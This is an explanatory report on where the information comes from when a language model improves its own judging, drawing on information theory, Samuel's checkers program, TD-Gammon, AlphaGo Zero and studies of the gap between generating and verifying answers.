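# Where the new information comes from when a language model improves its own judging

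## The question, and why self-improvement in judging looks impossible

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text and writes by drawing from those probabilities, one word at a time. Developers use such models both to produce answers and to mark them. A model is called a *solver* when it produces answers and a *judge* when it marks an answer as correct or incorrect, or picks the better of two. The same model can take either role. Judges are useful because models write faster than people can read. Developers use judges' verdicts to score benchmarks, filter data and provide the reward when training other models, so a judge's mistakes carry over into those scores, datasets and models.

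The usual ways to improve a model's judging rely on human labels or a stronger model to imitate. Some research groups have tried to train without either. *RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) had a model write judgments, score them itself and train on the scores, with human-verified labels used only to decide when to stop. The model's accuracy on a validation set rose by 12.9 points. It started with what it had learned in earlier training, and nobody told it which of its training verdicts were right, yet it ended up right more often. This seems to conflict with a theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. So how can a model learn to judge better from its own judgments?

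### What a judge does and how to measure it

A *pairwise* judge reads a prompt and two responses and names the better response. A *pointwise* judge reads a single response and gives it a score, or just accepts or rejects it. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) built both from Meta's Llama models. Its pairwise judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict, typically listing criteria, drafting its own reference answer and checking the two responses against it. Its pointwise judge ends with a number between 0 and 10. Pairwise judges are known for position bias, meaning that the verdict may change with the order of the responses. Some benchmarks therefore count a verdict as right only if it is right in both orders, so coin-flipping would score 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that *J1* started from scored 32.3% under that rule on JudgeBench, a set of hard response pairs.

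Measuring a judge's accuracy requires a *golden set*, a collection of prompts and responses for which somebody has already established the correct verdict, or *ground truth*. The simplest measure is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the ground truth, but it can be badly misleading. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) give the example of two judges looking for safety violations among 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless responses. Judge B catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to A's 85%, but a judge that never flagged anything would score 91.7% without catching a single violation. Collot and colleagues recommend *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on positive cases (here, violations) and its accuracy on negative cases. On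 that measure A scores 0.81, B scores 0.75, and the judge that never flags anything scores 0.50.

Pairwise tests mostly avoid this problem, since random ordering puts the better response first half the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) ran several judges over the same 400 pairs from RewardBench, a standard golden set. Five small open models were right 66% of the time on average, while three frontier models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the small models averaged 65% and the frontier models 71%. Accuracy therefore depends on both the judge and the questions, and the same judge can have little room to improve on one set but a lot on another.

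### How training changes a judge

A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the model gives a set of example texts higher probability. To fine-tune a judge, a developer collects written judgments that reached the right verdict and trains the model on them. A common variant uses *preference pairs*, each consisting of two outputs for the same prompt and a label marking the better one, and adjusts the weights to favour the better output.

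Reinforcement learning trains a model with a *reward*, a rule that assigns a number to whatever the model writes, so it needs no example texts. In the version that Whitehouse and colleagues used, the model writes several judgments of the same pair, and each judgment gets a reward, for instance 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then makes the judgments that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. This reinforces the reasoning that led to a right verdict along with the verdict itself, although no one has written down what good reasoning looks like. After training on 22,000 pairs, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 85.7% on RewardBench, up from 69.5%. But when Hossain and colleagues applied the same algorithm to three small open models, mean accuracy rose only from 61.3% to 62.0%.

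Whitehouse and colleagues had a correct verdict for every training pair, but the same kind of training can run without them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe versions of both methods in which the model scores itself. In one, the model answers each prompt many times, scores its answers by some measure of its own confidence, and fine-tunes on the answer that scored highest. In the other, the model's score for its own answer is the reward in reinforcement learning. The update rule is the same as before, and it works the same way whether the reward tracks the truth or the model's opinion. Training in which the model being trained computes every reward and label is a *closed loop*. One might suspect that a closed loop can only move probability towards answers the model already favours, an effect that Huang and colleagues call sharpening.

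### The size of the gap, in bits

Information theory makes it possible to say how much is missing. The *entropy* of an unknown quantity, written H, measures the uncertainty about it in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. The *mutual information* between two quantities is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

Suppose that a judge faces yes/no questions, that the true answer is "yes" for exactly half of them, and that the judge errs equally often on both halves. Before hearing the verdict, an observer has one full bit of uncertainty about the truth. After hearing a verdict from a judge of accuracy p, the observer has

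h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits left, so the verdict has conveyed 1 − h(p). For a judge that is right 70% of the time, h is 0.88 and each verdict conveys about 0.12 bits. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, h is 0.47 and each verdict conveys about 0.53. Over a thousand questions that comes to roughly 119 bits against 531. If a closed loop turns the 70% judge into the 90% judge, something must account for the other 0.41 bits per verdict.

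The better judge's accuracy is twenty points higher, an improvement of about a quarter, but its verdicts carry more than four times as many bits. These figures are realistic. The same formula gives about 0.08 bits per verdict for the small open models in Hossain and colleagues' comparison and about 0.60 for the frontier models. For *J1*, it gives an increase from 0.11 to 0.41.

A judge's verdicts can also be informative when most of them are wrong. A judge that is right only 10% of the time conveys 0.53 bits per verdict, as much as one that is right 90% of the time, because an observer who knows about the fault can reverse every verdict. Collot and colleagues make the same point about systematic misclassification. The instruction to reverse every verdict carries only one bit, yet it raises the judge's accuracy from 10% to 90% across all questions. But the judge cannot tell from its verdicts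 alone that it needs this instruction, since they can look the same to it whether they are nearly all right or nearly all wrong.

### The theorem, and what it proves

The theorem is the *data processing inequality*. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it compactly: for any function t,

I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Anything computed from X alone carries no more information about Y than X does. Suppose someone sees only the 70% judge's verdict on a question, not the question itself, and tries to give a better verdict. There are four fixed rules they could follow. Passing the verdict on is right 70% of the time, reversing it is right 30% of the time, and always saying "yes" or always saying "no" is right 50% of the time. Choosing among these rules at random gives an accuracy somewhere in between. No method can therefore beat 70%,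 or extract more than the 0.12 bits of information the verdict contained.

A model in training has more to work with than one old verdict, so the full argument needs a longer chain:

truth (T) → training data (D) → weights (W) → self-generated data (S) → new weights (W′).

Each arrow means that a link depends on the truth only through the links before it. People wrote the training data in a world where certain things were true; the first round of training turned the data into weights; the model then generated questions, answers and verdicts from those weights; and the closed loop trained on them. (Training starts from the old weights, so W′ depends on W as well as on S. It does no harm to treat W and S as a single link.) The inequality then gives

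I(T;W′) ≤ I(T;W) ≤ I(T;D).

The proof is short. Write the information that old and new weights jointly carry about the truth in two ways:

I(T;W,W′) = I(T;W) + I(T;W′|W) = I(T;W′) + I(T;W|W′).

In the first expression, the term I(T;W′|W) is zero because, given the old weights, the new ones depend only on the training recipe and random draws, and in a closed loop neither depends on the truth. In the second expression, the term I(T;W|W′) cannot be negative. Therefore I(T;W′) is at most I(T;W). Sampling a thousand answers gives evidence about the model, but the random draws add no information about the world. Repeating the loop a hundred times only lengthens the chain, so the bound still holds.

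This part of the sceptical case is strong and correct. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, apply it to systems in which one model sets tasks, solves them and verifies the solutions. All three roles use the same weights, so dividing the work creates no new information in the theorem's sense, and the loop must at some point get information from outside to keep improving. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) goes further, arguing that training a model to match its own outputs "is not itself an improvement operator" and that a credible loop must test candidate changes against some criterion other than similarity to the model's existing outputs.

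But look at which quantity the theorem limits. The ceiling on the new judge is everything the old weights hold about the truth. The 0.12 bits are something else, namely what came out when somebody asked the old model for a verdict in one particular way. Nothing forces those two numbers to be close. The judge also reads the question, and the question may itself settle the answer. For a verdict V on a question Q whose true answer is Y, the inequality says only that

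I(Y;V) ≤ I(Y;Q,W),

and the right-hand side can be a full bit while the left-hand side is 0.12.

There is a second gap between the theorem and the puzzle. Mutual information counts whatever an observer with unlimited computing power could recover. Xu and colleagues illustrate the trouble with intercepted messages in a cipher whose public key is known. In Shannon's sense the encrypted text carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. To any actual reader the encrypted text is worthless and the decrypted text is not. They therefore define information relative to a family 𝒱 of prediction methods that the observer can really run:

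I_𝒱(X→Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y|X),

where H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest average loss that any method in the family achieves when predicting Y without seeing X, and H_𝒱(Y|X) is the lowest it achieves with X in view. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome.) If 𝒱 contains every conceivable method, this is ordinary mutual information again. If it contains only feasible ones, decryption raises it from about zero to something substantial, and the data processing inequality fails.

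A judge is a *bounded observer*, meaning that it may lack the computation to work out what follows from what it already has. Mathematicians are bounded observers too. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms without any external information. Their "epiplexity" measures the structure that a bounded observer can learn from data. Huang and colleagues accordingly call self-improvement "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". That is a hypothesis about where the gains come from, and the theorem neither supports it nor rules it out.

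### Three situations

Whether a closed loop could in principle help depends on where the answer to a question is to be found.

Take first a question whose answer follows from the question alone. Is 2,147 × 3,209 equal to 6,889,723? The truth here has no entropy left once the question is on the table, and a judge that gets such questions wrong lacks computation and nothing else. Even a little computation goes a long way. Add up the digits of each factor, and then the digits of the result, until one digit remains: 2,147 gives 5 and 3,209 gives 5. Their product, 25, gives 7, and the proposed answer 6,889,723 also gives 7, so it passes. A correct product always passes this old schoolroom check, and if wrong products are spread evenly over the nine possible remainders, eight in nine of them fail it. On a balanced set of such questions a judge that knew this one trick would be right 94% of the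 time, and its verdicts would convey about 0.74 bits each, with no label from anyone. (The answer above is in fact correct.)

The answer may instead be stored in the weights and go unused. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" Reasoning from the question alone can't produce the answer, Oasis. But a model may well have read it, and may even answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail to name the band when asked about the club. To separate missing facts from inaccessible ones, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They counted the fact as stored if the model could complete the passage or answer a question placed directly after it. The strongest models they examined,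 GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts by this test. The same models failed to recall 25–33% of them when answering ordinary questions without written-out reasoning.

Two of their other results are directly relevant to judging. Models that struggled to produce the answer to a reversed question had no particular difficulty picking it out of a multiple-choice list, so a model may be a decent judge of answers it could not have given. Letting models reason before answering also recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of facts they had not stored. The reasoning made existing facts reachable without adding new ones.

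In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for unused knowledge inside the network. They trained a simple classifier to read a model's internal activity and predict whether a proposed answer was correct, then compared its rankings with rankings based on the model's own output probabilities. In three open models, the internal ranking was better by a relative margin of 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. On 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. But the classifier was trained on about 2,000 questions with known answers, so finding this knowledge required outside labels. The result does not show that a loop without labels can extract knowledge from the weights, and much of the dispute over self-training is about whether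 it can.

Finally, the model may have no way to derive the answer and no stored copy of it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. A birthday can't be worked out from general principles, and picking one date out of 365 takes about 8.5 bits of information. If the date never appeared in the training data, the weights hold none of those bits. Kalai and colleagues treat judging as classifying statements as valid or invalid, and show that errors in this classification carry over to the statements a model generates. They use birthdays absent from the training data as an example of facts that no classifier can learn, because they follow no pattern.

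A judge shown the true date and a random wrong one will pick the true one half the time, and no amount of closed-loop training will change that. The judge may become more certain, or it may learn from the scatter of its own answers that it does not know the date. Learning that is useful, but it does not make a forced choice between two dates more accurate. Kalai and colleagues mention that the correct date falls in autumn, and this outside information gives the reader about two of the missing 8.5 bits.

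Real test sets mix these situations, often within a single question. Checking a long answer about history, for example, may require both remembering a date and doing a subtraction. We therefore can't tell from an overall rise in accuracy what the training drew on.

### Four possible sources

When a judge gets better, then, its extra bits can come from computation, from stored knowledge, from its designers' assumptions or from outside signals.

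Computation means working out what follows from the question and whatever else is available to the model. Training can make the judge routinely carry out a check it used to skip, or can store the result of a long calculation for quick use later. Stored knowledge means facts and skills that earlier training put into the weights but that the judge was not using. Getting a model to use them is called *elicitation*. The distinction between computation and stored knowledge is not sharp. A model that multiplies correctly after training has done a computation, but the method was probably already in its weights.

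Designers' assumptions are easier to overlook because they are in the training procedure, not in a dataset. *J-Zero* (2026) needed preference pairs for a judge and had no labels. It took one answer from a model trained to solve tasks and another from a model trained to set them, and labelled the solver's answer as better. No person checked the pair, and the judge did not influence the label. The label depends on a belief about what the two kinds of training do to a model. To the extent that this belief is true, the label carries information the judge did not have. In the chain above, this adds an arrow from the truth to the new weights, through the designers' beliefs. The one-bit instruction to reverse a bad judge's verdicts is the same kind of assumption.

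An outside signal is anything that depends on the truth and reaches the model from beyond its own weights and outputs, such as a human label or the result of running a program. It is not always clear from a description of a method whether it uses one. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their judges on 22,000 synthetic pairs of responses, without human preference labels. In 17,000 of the pairs, the response labeled worse was one that a model had written to a deliberately altered version of the prompt, on the assumption that answering the wrong question makes for a worse answer. The other 5,000 pairs came from mathematics problems, and the response labeled worse was one that had failed to reach the known solution, which someone outside the model had to supply.

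## Game programs that trained their own position evaluators

Board games are the clearest case of a judge that improves without human labels. A program for checkers, backgammon or Go chooses moves using an *evaluator*, the part that judges which side is better off in a position. The rules of the game already determine the correct judgment. For example, every checkers position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, and unlimited computing power would be enough to work out which. A poor evaluator therefore lacks computation rather than facts about the world, and three famous programs supplied that computation by playing against themselves.

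### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that his IBM 704 program could learn in 8 to 10 hours of machine time to play better than he did. He gave it the rules, a "sense of direction" and a list of features that probably mattered, such as mobility, but did not specify how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

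The program scored a position by adding up its piece advantage and 16 other features, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. To choose a move, it looked ahead through its own legal moves and the opponent's replies, usually at least three moves deep and further when captures were pending. It scored the positions at the end of these lines and worked backwards, assuming it would pick the move with the highest score and the opponent would pick the move with the lowest. This gave the position on the board a *backed-up score*.

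Samuel's program could score a position quickly by applying its weights directly, or more slowly by looking ahead and applying the same weights to the positions that could follow. The slower score was usually better because looking ahead reveals captures and traps that the quick score misses. Samuel's learning procedure adjusted the weights to bring the quick score closer to the slower one.

The program saved its direct score for a position, and at its next turn it subtracted that score from the new backed-up score. Samuel called the difference delta. Suppose the direct score was +2, and the look-ahead then shows that the program will lose a piece whatever it does, for a score of −6. Delta is −8, so the features that had counted in the program's favour had probably received too much weight. If delta was positive, they had probably received too little. The program kept a running correlation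 between the sign of each feature's contribution and the sign of delta, and reset the weights from these correlations after each move. If a feature's correlation turned negative, the program reversed the feature's sign. If a feature repeatedly ranked last in correlation, the program moved it to the bottom of a reserve list and replaced it with another.

Samuel saw that this was circular, since "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial" that he wanted to improve. He argued that the quality of the scoring matters less the further the program looks ahead, because more of the evaluation comes from the moves themselves. An evaluator that always matched its own look-ahead would be equivalent to searching to the end of the game.

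That last claim needs a condition, which Samuel supplied in a footnote. The program might learn to rely on something that has nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. That number is the same before and after every move, so delta would always be zero and there would be nothing to correct. In symbols, the procedure tries to make the value V(s) of a position s equal to the best value reachable from it,

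V(s) = max V(s′),

where s′ ranges over the positions one move away (with a minimum in place of the maximum when the opponent is to move). Any constant satisfies this equation. Agreement between earlier and later verdicts is therefore no evidence that either is right, and something else has to tie V to winning. In a game that must end, it is enough to set V to the true result in every final position. The values one move from the end then follow, then those two moves from the end, and so on back to the start.

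Samuel's program could seldom search to the end of a game, so he used piece advantage as a measure of progress. He computed this term separately, counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces, and did not let learning change the term. He noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would only have made it better at losing them. The deltas would have shrunk just as they did in ordinary training. The sign of the piece-advantage term was a single bit of information that Samuel supplied, and it determined whether all the other learning helped or harmed the program's play.

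The anchor did not prevent every mistake. When an opponent blundered, delta came out positive, and the program wrongly treated its earlier evaluation as too low. Samuel therefore made the program's corrections smaller for positive deltas than for negative ones. For self-play, he split the program into two players, Alpha, which changed its weights during the game, and Beta, which kept its weights fixed. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After three losses, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a poor set of weights. In the first 28 games, at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them later regained it with the opposite sign. After Samuel's revisions, the weights became more stable, and Alpha won 18 games, lost 4 and drew 6 in the next series.

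A simpler version of the program left the scoring weights unchanged and only saved positions from its games, with the scores its search had given them. If a three-move search in a later game ended in a saved position, the stored score already reflected three moves of look-ahead, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. This is the clearest example of a gain that comes from computation alone. With some 53,000 stored positions, the program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings, but its middle game hardly improved. Middle-game positions vary too much to recur often, and Samuel estimated that he would need at least twenty times as many stored positions.

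By the time of his second paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel had greatly improved the program that adjusted its weights, but it still could not outplay masters. In a draft epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that learning by adjusting weights had soon approached a plateau. He also acknowledged that some expert knowledge had entered through the features he wrote, and called the improvement "more a triumph of brute speed" than proof of the method's merit. Brute speed is still an answer to this report's question, because it means that much of the improvement came from computation.

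### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program replaced Samuel's weighted sum with a small neural network and tied it to the results of games. As Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, explained, the network takes a position and estimates the chances of four outcomes: a normal win for White, a double-stakes win for White, and the same two for Black. It started with random weights. During training it played both sides, scoring the position after each legal move and choosing the one it rated best for the side to move. After every move the weights w changed by

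w_{t+1} − w_t = α (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) Σ_{k=1}^{t} λ^{t−k} ∇_w Y_k.

Here Y_t is the network's estimate at step t, and the difference Y_{t+1} − Y_t corresponds to Samuel's delta. The gradient ∇_w Y_k gives the direction in which to change the weights to raise the estimate made at step k. α sets the size of the change, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each difference also corrects estimates from earlier in the game. At the end of the game, the actual result z replaces the next estimate, so the difference becomes z − Y. Training therefore moves each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. Over many games, the results come to influence the estimates for earlier positions too.

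The dice were important partly because they bring games to an end. Even two players moving at random finish a game of backgammon within several thousand moves, but Tesauro pointed out that in a game without dice, a random network might cycle forever and never get a result. Dice also force the players into varied positions. Without them, self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on "some horrible strategy" that looks consistent when the program plays itself. Its evaluations would then be good for the positions it reaches and bad elsewhere, and self-play would not push it to explore further.

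A network that saw only the raw board reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. That matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from records of expert games and used features designed around expert concepts. When Tesauro gave the self-taught network the same features, it surpassed every earlier backgammon program. Against world-class players, version 1.0 lost 13 points in 51 games, version 2.0 lost 7 points in 38 games, and version 2.1 lost 1 point in 40 games. We can't tell from these matches how much look-ahead contributed, because version 2.0 had both a two-step search and much more training than version 1.0.

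TD-Gammon changed how experts play certain opening rolls in backgammon. For thirty years, nearly all of them had played these rolls with a risky move called slotting. TD-Gammon played out the position after each candidate move thousands of times with different dice, and slotting did worse than a safer move. A few leading players won tournaments with the safer move, and slotting almost disappeared. If Tesauro had trained the evaluator to agree with expert choices, it would have learned the experts' mistake.

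The evaluator was better at comparing positions than at scoring them. Its estimates were commonly off by a tenth of a point or more, which is too inaccurate for master play. But the positions a player chooses between in one turn are very similar, so the network overrated or underrated them all by about the same amount and usually still ranked them correctly. A pairwise judge can benefit in the same way when both responses share the feature it misjudges.

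### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, announced in 2017, combined self-play with a much deeper search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes one neural network that takes a Go position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which is a prediction of who will win. The network begins with random weights and sees no human games.

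Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows moves that have scored well so far, or that the network favours and the search has rarely tried, until it comes to a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program averages the result into the scores of the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the number of visits to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually pick much stronger moves than p does. The two sides play on in this way to the end, and the rules determine the winner, recorded as z = +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training then reduces the loss

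l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²,

where θ stands for the network's weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those the search arrived at, and the third discourages large weights. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

Samuel trained his evaluator to match its own look-ahead. In AlphaGo Zero, the look-ahead trains the move probabilities directly but affects the value network only through the games, where better moves can change who wins. The value network learns to predict who wins when the current program plays itself, which may differ from who would win under perfect play. The two should get closer as the program gets stronger.

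Silver and colleagues measured the network's strength after 40 days of training. It was rated 3,055 Elo without search and 5,185 with it. A 200-point lead on this scale means about a 75% chance of winning, so a player 2,130 points ahead would hardly ever lose. Yet without search, the network was rated close to AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which had defeated the European champion in 2015 using search spread over 176 graphics processors. So training had moved a great deal of computation into the weights, but much of the full player's strength still depended on a fresh search. The player without search chose the move the network rated most probable, however, so this comparison doesn't measure the accuracy of the value output.

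Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as the self-taught one on human games. It predicted the winners of professional games better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program beat the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Someone who used professional games as a golden set would therefore have chosen the weaker player's evaluator. The winner of a professional game depends on the mistakes that professionals make, which the self-taught network had never seen.

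DeepMind soon extended the method to other games with AlphaZero, the subject of *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). It played 100 chess games against the champion program Stockfish and, according to *truth from zero* (2017), won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Silver and colleagues listed the knowledge they had built into their program, which they described as learning "without human knowledge". The program was given the rules for which moves are legal, what position each move produces, and how to score a finished game. Its network was structured to match the grid of the board. The program also used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. Under the rules people normally use, the score isn't well defined if play stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territories, and random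 players can stop at any point. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives a result for any final board, and limited every game to 722 moves.

The code that applies these rules is separate from the network, so its ruling on who won is an outside signal. Each ruling carries at most one bit, so the results of the 29 million games in the 40-day run supplied at most 29 million bits, or about 3.6 megabytes. The results did not show which moves had decided a game. The program had to work that out by searching and by comparing millions of games, and in doing so it found many of the corner sequences that professionals use, and later others that they did not know.

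### How thinking can be informative

The data processing inequality did not prevent these programs from training their own evaluators, because in Shannon's sense there was nothing to learn once the rules were fixed. That is an awkward way to describe a program that went from random moves to beating every human player, and the awkwardness predates machine learning.

In a valid argument the premises already contain the conclusion, so by the usual measures a proof conveys no information, yet people prove theorems to find things out. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". In the 1970s he resolved it by distinguishing two kinds of information. Deduction leaves *depth information* unchanged but can increase *surface information* by exposing hidden contradictions in possibilities that had seemed open. A search in Go does something similar when it finds that a seemingly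 safe group of stones is dead. The group's survival was never consistent with the rules and good play, but nobody could see that at a glance.

A probability is normally supposed to change only when new evidence arrives. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the term *dynamic probability* for one that changes through thinking alone, and used chess as an example. By ordinary standards, the probability that White can force a win from a given position is already 0 or 1, but a player who has not done the analysis may reasonably say 0.6, then 0.9 after ten minutes' thought. AlphaGo Zero's estimates change in the same way when it searches.

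The psychologist Tania Lombrozo has studied "learning by thinking", in which people learn without new observations by explaining something to themselves, imagining how events would unfold, drawing analogies or reasoning. In a 2024 article, she argued that AI systems can learn this way too. On her account, learning without new observations is not a paradox, because a mind with limited resources can't keep everything it knows in a form that suits every question. It has to rework its knowledge when a question comes up, and the reworked form is new to it.

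Finzi and colleagues give their epiplexity an exact definition. Take some data X and a limit T on running time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to such data within the limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data given the program. For the best program, P*, the first term is the *epiplexity* of X, S_T(X) = |P*|, and the second is its *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X). A string of coin flips has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because it has almost no regularities for a program to describe. A string that alternates 0 and 1 has little of either. Epiplexity is high only when the data contain regularities that take a long program to describe. In practice, Finzi and colleagues use neural networks as the programs and estimate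 epiplexity from how far, and for how long, the prediction error falls during training.

Both quantities depend on the time limit, and both can grow through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the result of applying a simple rule 48 times to a row of 64 black or white cells. Under one rule, the result was easy to predict, and the models soon had nothing left to learn. Under another, the result looked random, and the models made no progress. Under a third, the models' predictions kept improving during training, and the measured epiplexity was high. The three rules are equally short and took the same amount of computation, so computation can produce structure, noise or little of either.

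Their theorems deal mainly with the noise. A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin flips. If such generators exist, as cryptographers assume, then to an observer limited to polynomial time (running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), the long string has nearly the maximum possible entropy, but its epiplexity stays close to a constant.

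Another theorem concerns one-way permutations, which scramble a string of n bits in a way that is easy to compute and hard to undo. Let X be a random string and Y its scrambled version. Each determines the other, so in Shannon's terms it makes no difference which one an observer sees first. For an observer limited to polynomial time it does:

H_poly(X|Y) + H_poly(Y) > H_poly(Y|X) + H_poly(X) + ω(log n).

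The symbol ω(log n) stands for a gap that grows faster than the logarithm of n. An observer who has X can compute Y, but one who has only Y, like the reader of an encrypted message, remains uncertain about X even though Y leaves only one possibility. The theorem proves that limited computing power can cause this uncertainty. It is about entropy, not epiplexity, so it does not prove that training will produce anything learnable.

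Finzi and colleagues ask where the information in AlphaZero's network comes from. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and a program for perfect play is also short, since it only has to try every line to the end. Yet the trained network has tens of millions of parameters. They argue that the short program is useless to anyone who cannot run it. An observer with limited time needs a longer program, full of patterns that replace the calculations it has no time to do. Thousands of processor-hours of training produce those patterns, and to such an observer the trained network is different from a description of the training procedure.

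They found some support for this with the cells. Models that had to predict the state after 64 steps in one go learned more and more patterns as their computing budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, models that worked through the intermediate states did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because those models had learned the simple rule. The mathematical support for large amounts of structure is weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, which they concede is very modest. For anything larger, they rely on measurements.

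High epiplexity also does not mean that what a model has learned is useful. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same human chess games, with either the moves or the final board written first. Putting the board first made the data harder to predict and gave it higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning on two new tasks, the models trained on board-first data were clearly better at judging how large an advantage one side had, but no better at solving chess puzzles. Nobody could have predicted from the epiplexity figure alone which task the additional structure would help with.

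The definition measures the length of the program needed to predict the data, whatever the data are about, so it doesn't depend on truth either. Games of give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, presumably contain as much learnable structure as ordinary games. An evaluator trained on them could learn a great deal and would still favour the wrong side in an ordinary game. Computation explains how such an evaluator can learn more, but what it learns about depends on the rule that decides who has won.

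### Where no rule declares a winner

A language model judging an essay or a piece of research lacks most of what these programs relied on. Samuel chose checkers partly because its rules are definite and known, and he remarked that many economically important problems don't have such rules. Silver and colleagues describe their method as most directly applicable to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players can see the full state of the game.

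The most important difference between a game and an essay is that an essay has no final position. A developer can still train a model's quick verdict on an essay to match its slower one, as Samuel did. But Samuel argued for trusting the slower verdict because look-ahead replaces opinion with fact, since a capture found three moves ahead really is available. When a language model thinks longer about whether an essay is persuasive, each step is another opinion from the same weights. Longer thought does help with things the model can work out, such as whether a sum is correct or the essay contradicts itself. On everything else, the quick and slow verdicts may come to agree without either being right, as with Samuel's imagined program that counts the squares.

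The designer of an essay judge could look for a substitute for piece advantage, such as the number of sources an essay cites. Piece advantage works in checkers partly because search under the game's rules can correct it. If giving up a piece wins the game, a deep enough search finds the win. An essay judge has no comparable way to discover that an essay with many sources is bad.

Research also differs from a game in that some of the information needed to judge it has to be observed in the world. Tesauro noted that a program can generate unlimited experience of backgammon, whereas one that trades in financial markets may have only a fixed amount of historical data. A model that judges research proposals is limited in a similar way. It can find a flaw in the statistics by reasoning, but if the outcome of an experiment doesn't follow from what is already known, someone has to run the experiment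 to find out.

Finally, games make it easy to check whether training has worked. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far before it could generate the training games. Two models that judge essays cannot play each other, so if they disagree, finding out which has improved requires the correct verdicts, or at least outside evidence about them.

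## How much better models check answers than produce them

A good answer is often easier to recognise than to produce. Finding two factors of 6,889,723 takes a long search, but checking that 2,147 and 3,209 are factors takes one multiplication. If language models are also better at checking answers than producing them, a model can write many answers to a question, keep the ones it judges to be right, and train on those. This may help with tasks such as writing essays, which have no final position to learn from as a game does.

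In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much better models check answers than produce them across seven families of open models. Their measure, the *generation–verification gap*, is how much a solver's answers improve when a judge's verdicts are used to choose which ones to keep.

### Working out the gap

Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers y that a solver f gives to questions x. If answers are simply right or wrong, J(f) is the solver's accuracy. Let û_g(x,y) be the score that a judge g gives to an answer, and let w be a rule that turns scores into weights, for instance 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Reweighting the solver's answers gives a new distribution,

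f_g(y|x) ∝ f(y|x) · w(û_g(x,y)),

and the gap is

gap(f,g) = J(f_g) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. The calculation involves no training. It measures how much the solver would improve if training made it match the filtered answers exactly.

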